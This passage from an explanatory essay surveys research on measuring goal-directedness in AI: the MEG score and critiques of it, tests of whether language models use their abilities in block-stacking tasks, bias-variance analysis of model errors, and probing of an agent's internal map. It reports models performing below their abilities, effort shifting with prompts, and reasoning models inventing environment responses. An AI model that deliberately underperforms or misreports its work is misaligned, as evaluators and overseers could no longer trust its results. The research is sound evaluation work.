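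In their other experiment, they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and calculated the MEG score of the best policy for each target. The score fell as the target grew, because doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies do well. A low score can therefore mean that the goal was easy. By the same reasoning, a woman who escapes from a burning theatre with forty exits would score lower than one who escapes from a theatre with a single exit, but we wouldn't conclude that she was trying less hard to get out.

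The score also depends on what the utility function can be about. If it can be about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest score for some utility function, much as Shah argued that any behaviour maximises something. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only outcomes such as where the mouse ends up. But if they leave out the outcome the system is pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low, and they warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't prove there isn't one.

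Calculating MEG may be impractical for large systems. Xu and Rivera propose a simpler test in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They check whether a policy is close to the best one for many reward functions that each reward very few states. They tried this only in toy environments.

### The missing cheese and the black hole

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard criticise MEG in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, mostly by changing the mouse example.

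Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese from the mouse's grid. Every route is then equally good, so they argue that wandering becomes indistinguishable from looking for cheese, and that any agent would count as directed toward whatever it can't affect. MEG avoids this by giving every route a score of 0. They reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in this grid, so all routes are equally goal-directed. That is true, but a score of 0 means that none of them is evidence of a goal. A better objection is that a mouse might search every corner of the empty grid for cheese, like Scheffler's cat at the empty mouse hole, and still score 0. To find out what the mouse wanted, we would have to test it in a grid with cheese.

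Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the mouse with a stone. The stone has only one option, so guessing at random predicts its behaviour perfectly, and it too scores 0. They accept that MEG may already deal with stones.

They are less sure about a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it moves. They think the verdict depends on how we model the situation, since the mouse's choices could lead to different states with the same utility. But if the utility is the same either way, every imaginary agent is equally likely to go left or right, and the score is again 0. It can be above 0 only if we choose a different utility function, such as one that rewards the mouse for falling in from the left.

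MEG does not resolve the objection about how finely we describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. If every piece in the experiment is cheddar, the goals "get cheese" and "get cheddar" receive the same score. We could put cheddar on one side and brie on the other, but that wouldn't show whether the mouse wants any cheddar or only that brand. Each experiment can rule out some descriptions but will always leave others untested.

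Another unsolved problem arises when there are two mice. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice may depend on the other's, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations soon become impractical.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. This seems right about which goal a system has. But as with efficiency, once we fix the goal, the options and what the mouse can observe, anyone who calculates the score correctly will get the same answer. Similarly, the speed of someone walking along a train depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but it is objective once we choose. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using such measures as practical tools,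 provided that people state their assumptions.

### Do language models use the abilities they have?

To separate trying from ability, Everitt and colleagues judge a model by how well it uses the abilities it has, and measure those abilities first. Their formula is

$$\frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result its abilities allow} - \text{random result}}$$

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give a 15 cm tower on average, and the model's skill at measuring would allow it to reach 18 cm. If it builds a 17 cm tower, it scores (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

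The researchers gave models four tasks in a simulated world of blocks.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks, then build the highest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights and picking the best |
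| Plan and execute | Do the same, and build the towers step by step | The same, plus building towers to order |
| Combined | Do the same with blocks of unknown height | All of the above |

In the tasks that involved building two towers, 20% of the model's actions randomly changed into other actions, and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared.

The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: three versions of Gemini, three of GPT and two of Claude, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models are now well over a year old. Each did every task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's responses.

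Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short when measuring the blocks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, noted that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers.

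Those extra measurements would have been worth taking, and there was no limit on how many the models could take. The typical error in a measurement was 10% of the block's height. If a model measures a 9 cm block and a 10 cm block once each, it has about a 23% chance of getting a higher reading for the shorter one. If it measures each block nine times, the chance that the shorter block's average is higher falls to about 1%.

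A model's success at the task did not determine its score for using its abilities. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. The GPT-4 models scored lower because they were almost perfect at building towers to order but did no better than the others on the whole task.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" also improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, though neither sentence changed what the model was able to do. Even with encouragement, most of the shortfall remained, and the model still performed far below what its abilities allowed.

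Text length could also explain the shortfall, since models sometimes do worse when they have a lot of text to keep track of, and the larger tasks involve more of it. Everitt and colleagues checked this by taking the Gemini models through the small tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so text length can't be the full explanation. Their developers may also have trained them to be brief or to finish quickly, in which case a model that stops measuring may be pursuing another goal, like the woman who misses her exercise to help her brother move house.

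The score also assumes that models try hard at the small tasks. If a model is careless on those too, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and its score will be too high. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) instead measures effort separately from performance. It also examines whether models' reports about their own motivation are related to what they do.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

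Another way to learn something from failures is to see whether they resemble one another. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same questions many times and divided their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and a model answers 11, 13, 11 and 13. The average is 12, so the squared bias is 4. Each answer is 1 away from the average, so the variance is 1. The total error is their sum, 5. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which here is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. It would have been 0 if the model had answered 12 every time, and 1 if it had answered 8, 12, 8 and 12.

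They adapted this formula for multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and software bugs that the models had to fix. The models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They usually answered each question at least 30 times.

The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hard questions tend to need more reasoning, but this didn't fully explain the pattern. When the researchers divided the answers to each science question into those with more and less reasoning than usual, the answers with more reasoning were less consistent but about as accurate. But giving models a larger allowance for reasoning made most of them slightly more consistent. So a long answer may be a sign that the model had difficulty, and longer reasoning may not itself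 cause the inconsistency.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions they tended to be less consistent, but this trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. If so, a system can learn a fairly accurate goal while it is still bad at reaching it.

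They conclude that advanced AI systems will probably fail at complex tasks in inconsistent ways that don't reflect any stable goal. Inconsistent failures are evidence against a system steadily pursuing the wrong goal, but only weak evidence against its pursuing the right one. If a poor darts player aims at the bullseye and his darts scatter evenly around it, his bias is 0 and his error-incoherence is 1, even though he aimed at the same spot every time.

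Consistent errors are ambiguous too. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is probably mistaken rather than trying to mislead people. Hägele and colleagues also accept that if developers train a system toward an objective they didn't intend, consistent errors could come to make up most of its error as it becomes more capable.

### Wrong moves on a wrong map

Knowing what a system believed about its surroundings would help to distinguish a bad aim from a mistaken belief. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find this out for GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model had to reach a goal square in grids with 7 to 15 squares on each side. It received a complete map of each grid as text, so it had all the information it needed.

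Rajcic and Søgaard had doubted that anyone could find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and another program couldn't identify which task a network had learned from its weights, the fixed numbers that training produces. Arghal and colleagues instead trained a program to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its activations, the numbers it computes as it works on a particular input. The reconstructions identified about 70% of the squares correctly. They showed roughly where the agent and the goal were, but showed the walls only vaguely.

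The researchers then checked each move against both the real grid and the reconstructed one. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. The share was as high as 88.4% in grids with few walls, but only 37.4% in the most maze-like ones. In many of its failures, the model may therefore have taken a sensible step toward the goal's position in the reconstructed grid, much like the mouse that doesn't understand draughts.

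The figure probably overstates how many errors the model's picture explains, because an error with some other cause will sometimes fit the reconstructed grid by chance. About 87% of the model's moves were right on the real grid and 82.5% on the reconstructed one, so the reconstruction can't be exactly what the model was using. It also isn't certain that the activations the researchers read caused the moves. When they altered activations in only one layer, the model's behaviour didn't change. It changed only when they altered all the layers together, and only at certain points in the text.

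Some of the model's wrong moves had a different pattern. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it toward the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key about two-thirds of the time. This adds no steps if the model then carries on to the goal, but it does suggest that something besides the goal influenced its choice. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with making progress in games.
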